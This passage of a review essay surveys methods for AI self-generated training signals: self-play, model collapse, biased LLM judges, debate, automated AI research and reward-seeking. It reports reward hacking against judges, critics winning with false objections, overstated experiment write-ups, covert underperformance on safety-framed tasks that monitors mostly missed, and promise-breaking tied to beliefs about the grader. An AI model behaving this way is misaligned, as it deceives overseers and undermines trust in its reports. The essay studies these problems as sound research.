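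Other systems have kept improving for longer. *RemoteZero* (2026) trained a model to reason about satellite and aerial images without human labels, and its test accuracy rose from 63.2% after the first round to 71.3% after the sixth. The last round added only half a point, but the paper's experiments with a growing supply of images suggest that the fixed supply mainly caused the plateau. In *MM-Zero* (2026), models create their own visual problems. The paper reports that an 8B model's score on visual mathematics rose from 50.7% to 54.1% after three rounds and 56.6% after five, with a separate language model marking the test answers.

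### Model collapse and real data

Model collapse is the decline that can occur when each generation of models trains on the output of the one before. It can happen through chance alone, without a bad judge or a misleading reward. Suppose a rare style makes up 1% of a model's output, and the next model trains on 100 documents from it. There is a 37% chance that none of the 100 is in that style, in which case the next model has no examples of it, and neither will any model trained on that model's output.

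Gerstgrasser and colleagues argue in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that this happens only if synthetic data replaces the human data. If ten of the 100 documents always come from people, a lost style has about a 10% chance of returning in each generation. In the paper's experiments, models deteriorated when each generation's synthetic data replaced the earlier data, but not when it was added to the original human data.

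*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) applies this idea to R-Zero by showing the proposer a few human-written examples and including human questions of medium difficulty in the solver's training. R-Quest also keeps some of its original labelled questions in every round.

Human data can preserve variety, but a model can't use it to check whether its majority answer to a new question is right. Song and colleagues point to reliable verification as another way to prevent collapse, but that again requires finding a reliable verifier.

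### How good are the judges?

A model acting as a judge can mark work where a vote makes no sense, such as a story or a research report. But models tend to mark their own work generously. When Song and colleagues asked models to mark their own mathematics answers out of ten, every model gave ten most often.

Judges can also mistake style for quality. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* tested nine models on 150 examples chosen to expose biases about an answer's length, its formatting, and its confident or professional tone, with 50 examples for each. The table shows how often some of the judges preferred the right answer, without and with a rubric.

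| Judge | Length | Formatting | Tone |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o-Mini | 24% → 66% | 40% → 52% | 48% → 74% |
| GPT-5.1 | 62% → 78% | 50% → 76% | 50% → 70% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 30% → 68% | 28% → 74% | 50% → 82% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 56% → 76% | 46% → 82% | 48% → 94% |
| RM-R1, trained as a judge | 58% → 78% | 34% → 50% | 50% → 66% |
| Average of all nine | 48% → 75% | 42% → 70% | 51% → 78% |

Without a rubric, these judges were on average no better than the 50% expected from guessing between two answers, and somewhat worse than that on formatting. Rubrics helped every judge on every bias. The examples were chosen to be misleading, so judges should do better on ordinary answers. With only 50 examples per bias, small differences between judges mean little.

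Still, misleading examples matter for training, because a model rewarded by a judge will try many kinds of answer, and if longer ones get better marks, it will learn to write longer ones. A rubric makes this harder, but judges using one were still wrong on about a quarter of the examples. Somebody also has to write the rubric, and a model that writes its own may leave out what it overlooks when judging.

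*J-Zero* (2026) trains the judge along with the proposer and solver, so that it can improve as they do. A better judge might detect subtler faults, but it still needs a source of correction that doesn't share its mistakes.

### Who scored MASS?

*Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most ambitious recent evidence for self-grading. Its method, MASS, uses one model, Qwen3.6-27B, to do research tasks, judge the results and plan how to do better. GPT-5.5 wrote the tasks, which came from finance, robotics and pharmacy.

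Each cycle has two stages. In the first, the model writes a plan that divides a task among several copies of itself, carries it out, compares the result with its best so far, and revises the plan. In the second, it carries out the best plan for each task 18 times and ranks the results. The researchers then train the model on records of the top 15, with the plan removed from the original prompt, so that it learns to organise the work without being told how.

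After two cycles, the model's score per output token was 1.2 to 1.6 times as high as before on four research benchmarks. The model didn't grade its own work in these tests. The table lists the grader for each benchmark and includes two programming benchmarks on which the scores fell slightly.

| Benchmark | Scored by | Before | After two cycles |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| ScienceAgentBench | Running the submitted program | 28.8% | 31.7% |
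| DSBench | Hidden test data | 0.473 | 0.482 |
| MLR-Bench | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.58 | 2.40 |
| AstaBench (hard tasks) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a checklist | 0.053 | 0.067 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Hidden tests | 37.5% | 35.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Test suite | 62.6% | 61.1% |

The proportional gains are largest on the two benchmarks marked by language models, but they came from finishing more often, which is useful but isn't the same as doing better research. On MLR-Bench, which asks for a complete research paper, the model delivered 31 of 60 papers before training and 50 of 60 afterwards. A missing paper scores zero. The average mark for a delivered paper fell from 3.07 to 2.88 out of 10. On AstaBench, the model delivered 91 of 120 reports, up from 60, and the average mark for a delivered report also fell slightly. The extra papers may have been on harder topics, so the lower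 averages don't prove that quality fell.

Programs scored the other two research benchmarks. The 2.9-point gain on ScienceAgentBench exceeded the standard deviation between runs, which was 1.5 points before training and 2.0 after. But each model had only three runs, and the researchers don't claim the difference is statistically significant. On DSBench, scores rose by only 2%, a gain smaller than the variation between runs, so nearly all the improvement in score per token came from shorter output.

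Lee and colleagues also report more convincing results on three research tasks kept out of training. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 preferred the trained model's work to the original model's in 53.9% of judgements after one cycle and 69.9% after two. The model's agreement with those judges also rose from 73% to 93%, although it was trained only on examples of doing tasks. So a model can become a better judge by learning to do the work, at least by the standards of two stronger models.

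MASS also had more external feedback than a majority vote provides. Its tasks involved writing and running code, and the instructions for collecting training examples required the model to test each part before building on it. If a program crashed or produced no output, the model got information that didn't depend on its own judgment. MASS's two cycles are also too few to reveal the kind of decline seen in R-Zero, which was still improving the 4B model after two rounds.

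## Proposals for AI that generates its own training signal

R-Zero's later rounds made its models worse partly because the models were rewarded for agreeing with themselves, which doesn't reveal when they are wrong. Other proposals base the reward on something harder to game, such as real-world events, program output, an opponent's criticism or the results of AI experiments. Each keeps only part of what made self-play work in closed games.

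### Rewards from measured consequences

David Silver led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton helped found modern reinforcement learning. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton argue that imitating people probably can't make AI superhuman in many important fields. A fixed set of examples stops being useful once a model can do better than the examples. They want agents to learn instead from the results of their own actions over months or years.

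Silver and Sutton call rewards grounded when they are based on the consequences of an agent's actions. For a cake recipe, a grounded reward could come from someone who eats the cake and reports how it tasted. An expert who rates the recipe after only reading it is judging in advance, so an agent trained on that rating can't discover a recipe that is better than the expert realises. Their other examples of grounded rewards include exam results for a language tutor and carbon dioxide measurements for an agent working on global warming.

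One measurement rarely captures everything a user wants, so "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (Silver and Sutton, 2025) proposes a reward with two levels. At the lower level, the agent learns from a reward that a neural network calculates by combining several measurements to suit the user's goal. For "improve my fitness", these might be heart rate, sleep and steps. At the upper level, the user's occasional feedback retrains the network. A little human data could then direct a lot of learning.

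Under this proposal, as in a closed game, the agent's own opinion doesn't decide the result. But the agent no longer has a perfect simulator or an exact score. AlphaGo Zero could play millions of games in days, while testing a six-week exercise plan takes six weeks. Silver and Sutton consider this delay a possible safety benefit because it could slow AI self-improvement.

The agent also has more ways to cheat than one whose answers are checked by running Python code. A fitness agent can raise a user's step count by persuading them to walk, but it could also suggest that they shake the phone or, if it has access to the app, edit the count itself.

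Silver and Sutton reply that the reward can change too. People set goals for one another and revise them when they see someone exploiting them. An AI system could likewise respond to signs of human concern by correcting a bad reward before that reward led to great harm. They accept that this doesn't guarantee perfect alignment.

Their reply is convincing for cheating that users notice in time, but weaker for cheating that also fools the user. If the fitness agent exaggerates the user's progress, the user may be more satisfied, and retraining the reward on that satisfaction would reinforce the exaggeration.

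The paper reports no experiment with an agent of this kind. Its main example is AlphaProof, which began with about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more, but Lean checked those proofs exactly. Silver and Sutton concede that earlier self-play agents "did not leap the gap" from simulation to reality, but they expect agents that can use computers and act in the world to do so. Sutton presented the ideas again in a 2025 Amii talk, *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design*. The closest evidence so far comes from projects such as Sony AI's table tennis robot, where data from real matches corrected the training, although table tennis still has an exact score.

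### Pretraining on programs

Most language models are first pretrained to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection written by people. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) instead trained a learner network on the output of programs written by a generator network. Both networks started with random parameters.

The programs run on a universal machine, which can in principle carry out any computation. Its language has eight basic instructions and ten shortcuts. Every string of instructions runs, so an untrained generator can start at once, which it couldn't do in Python.

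Each round of training has four steps:

1. The generator writes new programs. The system adds some older ones and altered copies of programs that earned high rewards.
2. The machine runs them, and each produces a sequence of numbers from 0 to 255. One simple program prints 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and so on.
3. The learner predicts each number from the ones before it, and training makes the correct numbers more probable.
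4. The generator receives a reward for each program and learns to write more like the best ones.

The researchers first considered rewarding programs whose output was hard to predict. But a program can print random numbers, which are as hard to predict as possible and teach nothing. They chose a reward that measures whether a program continues what the learner has been learning. Leaving out an adjustment for the size of the learner's training steps, it is

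| g · (θ_half − θ_now) |

Here θ_now is the learner's current parameters and θ_half is its parameters halfway through the training so far. The gradient, g, shows how the error on the program's output would change if each parameter increased.

Suppose the learner has two parameters and θ_half − θ_now is (3, 0). A program the learner has already mastered has a gradient near (0, 0), so its reward is close to 0. A program that prints noise might have a gradient of (0, 2), which is perpendicular to (3, 0), so its reward is also 0. A program with a gradient of (2, 0) has a reward of 6.

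The researchers then tested the learner on real text, images, sound, code and DNA, without training it on any of them. Its loss, or prediction error, fell predictably as they used more computing power, following the formula

loss = E + A × C^(−b)

where C is computing power, E is a floor that the loss approaches, and A and b are constants. On text, b was 0.123, so ten times as much computing power removes about 25% of the loss above the floor. The table compares b with published values for models trained directly on each kind of data.

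| Data | b after self-play | b after training on real data |
|---|---:|---:|
| Web text | 0.123 | 0.048–0.099 |
| Small images | 0.145 | 0.065–0.10 |
| Speech, 8-bit | 0.260 | 0.12–0.14 |
| C code | 0.116 | 0.17 |

The value of b describes only how quickly the loss approaches its floor, so a higher b doesn't mean that programs are better training data than text. A model whose loss falls quickly towards 4 will always do worse than one whose loss falls slowly from 3 towards 1. Cowsik and colleagues expect self-play to have the higher floor, since programs can teach general patterns such as repetition and nesting but not facts about a particular world, such as which side of the road people drive on in Japan.

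The predictable fall shows that some of what helps a model predict real data can come from computation alone. The choice of programs also matters, because the loss fell much more slowly when the researchers drew programs at random from the same machine. By round 512, the generator had written a program that printed a Fibonacci sequence, which none of 164 million randomly sampled programs did. The learner could also reverse strings with almost 100% accuracy after seeing enough examples in its input.

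Training on human-designed artificial grammars, a simpler method, gave lower losses than self-play on text and code, though self-play did better on images, music and speech.

It isn't clear whether the trend continues in models large enough to be useful. The largest network had fewer than 25 million parameters, and the researchers used the loss on web text and DNA to choose their training settings, so real data had a small influence on the training. Starting from the self-play model reduced the amount of real audio needed before training levelled off, from 496 million bytes to 320 million. But by the end, its advantage in loss over a model trained from scratch had shrunk greatly, and the comparison leaves out the computation used for self-play.

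This method keeps a closed game's fixed rules and exact results, because the machine determines every output. But the generator's reward measures only whether the learner can still learn from a program, not whether what it learns is useful elsewhere.

### Debate before a judge

Debate, a training method Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, addresses tasks where no program can check the answer. Two AI systems argue opposing sides of a question, and a judge, who may know less than either, picks the winner. Suppose a solution has 40 steps and step 23 is wrong. A judge who couldn't find the error alone may recognise it once the opposing system points it out.

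Debate restores the two-player zero-sum setting in which self-play has a guarantee. But the guarantee now applies to winning the judge's verdict, so even a perfect debater may win by exploiting the judge's biases.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) uses debate as the basis for a safety case, an argument that a system is safe enough to use. The best experimental evidence comes from Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a language model supplies the reward. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition mathematics problems. The same model solved problems as "Alice" and criticised the solutions as "Bob". The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was not updated during training. It gave eight verdicts on each solution. If six favoured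 Alice, Alice earned a reward of 0.75 and Bob earned 0.25.

The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results, except in one comparison, where they rewarded correct answers directly.

| Training | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---:|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between using the judge alone and using the correct answers, but its effect after accuracy peaked matters more. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer. On a task without known answers, nobody could tell when accuracy had peaked and stop training there.

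The critic also learned to exploit the judge's preference for length. In early runs its criticisms became much longer, and it won on almost every problem. Limiting them to 150 words fixed this but left less room for careful explanations. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless designers restrict the players. They describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to win with false objections.

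People may be better judges than weak models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate raised the accuracy of human groups from 45.8% to 65.3% when the researchers combined their judgements by weighted voting. Weaker language models mostly showed no comparable gain, and debate sometimes made them less accurate. These results are compatible with the Gemini result, because Kenton and colleagues found that the main benefit came during training, when the critic made it harder for the solver to learn to deceive the judge. But they are a reason for caution about training in which no person judges a debate.

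### AI research as a training loop

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives March 2028 as the company's target for an automated AI researcher. Such a system could find better training methods, use them to build a better successor and repeat the process. The training signal would come from experiments. Training a small model on a fixed budget to minimise its error on hidden data is much like a closed game. But there is no exact score for choosing a question worth studying or deciding whether a result will hold in a much larger model.

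A model's report of an experiment can also be misleading even when every number in it is accurate. Suppose an agent tries 20 changes to a training method, none of which has any real effect, and the scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the best of the 20 will look about 1.9 points better than the original method. If the agent reports only that run and concludes that the change helped, it will be wrong. Repeating the winning run would expose the mistake.

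In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, but their write-ups overstated these results. A reward based on the measured gain would encourage better methods, while one based on the write-up could encourage exaggeration. Two newer models, which already knew of the human method, did better but didn't fully solve the task.

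Reports can also leave out poor effort. In OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items on coding tasks framed as safety research and about 16% on matched tasks framed as capabilities research. The model didn't disclose that it was doing worse work, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it.

Optimists can point to rapid progress inside AI companies. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimates that its agents completed 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing code that serves models to users. Anthropic estimated in a September 2026 post that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development work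 in August, up from less than 1% in February. That estimate relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models.

The evaluation organisation METR had access to internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Outsiders can't fully check these estimates because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

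This is the best evidence that AI research can feed back into itself, which doesn't require AI to make great discoveries on its own. If models only run experiments and fix code faster, people can still test more of their own ideas. A sceptic would reply that "well-specified tasks" are the ones most like closed games, and that Epoch AI's models mostly failed at inventing the method.

None of these measurements describes a closed loop in which research results train the next model without human direction. MASS came closer by training a model on its own research attempts, but only for two cycles.

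### Learning the task or learning the grader

A model can get high rewards by trying to do what its developers want or to work out what the grader rewards. If the grader rewards only what the developers want, the two look identical in training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second tendency reward-seeking and presents a way to measure it.

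Researchers trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. One set stated that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other stated the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. They used documents rather than a prompt instruction because a capable model might recognise the instruction as a test.

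The table shows how often two versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in one reinforcement-learning run, broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's behaviour depended far more than the earlier version's on what it believed about the grader. Sensitivity to the grader also rose on average across 14 coding tests, while sensitivity to other authorities changed comparatively little. Neither version had received safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that people used.

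The effect may not be universal. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate it in the open model Olmo 3 by comparing versions from before and after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, and didn't find it.

Why would more training make a model more interested in its grader? Any trait that goes along with higher rewards can spread, even if it doesn't cause them. Suppose half of a model's answers involve reasoning about the grader, and these succeed 60% of the time while the others succeed 40% of the time. If training makes answers more common in proportion to their reward, the share with such reasoning changes by

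covariance of trait and reward / average reward = 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1

so it rises from 50% to 60%. This is a simple case of the Price equation from evolutionary biology. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applied the equation to a language model learning to solve school mathematics problems. It found that a feature's initial correlation with reward helped predict whether the feature would become stronger or weaker, though not exactly how much.

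Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for the same computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, including reward-seeking. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to the same hypothesis. In that model, enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominate even if it starts out very rare.

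If 10,000 training attempts are spread evenly across ten environments, a trick that works in only one of them can be reinforced about 1,000 times. With 1,000 environments, that falls to about ten. Working out what the grader rewards can be reinforced in all 10,000 attempts in both cases.

Trying to do what people want is also a general strategy, so varied training should favour it over narrow tricks. But if the grader is wrong on 5% of tasks, a model that always does what was intended scores 95%, while a perfect reward-seeker scores 100%. The variety that helped XLand's agents with new tasks could therefore make an unwanted goal carry over to new tasks along with useful skills.

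Letting the model choose its own reward isn't a solution. Zhong (2026, *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*) trained a small language model 60 times on the same questions, mostly about itself, using its own ratings of its answers from 0 to 9 as the reward. All 60 runs ended up somewhat different. One model talked like a Party loyalist, and another praised its own answers as complete and worth full marks. Zhong describes it as a toy project, but it shows how much chance can change a model when nothing outside it limits the reward.

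Optimists argue that developers can use the same training to teach good behaviour. OpenAI trained a model with a small amount of reinforcement learning on realistic conversations about health, law, education and other subjects. The conversations tested traits such as honesty and openness to correction under pressure. OpenAI reports evidence that such training can make models broadly safer and more beneficial. If that holds, the tendency of general strategies to spread could benefit people.

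The main reason for doubt, given by Højmark and colleagues, is that a reward-seeker would also do well on alignment tests if it expected the grader to reward good behaviour. Adding more kinds of training task can't separate reward-seeking from a real motive to behave well if a model correctly predicts the grader every time. One informative experiment would be to give OpenAI's model the two sets of invented documents and see whether it stays honest when it believes the grader rewards lying.
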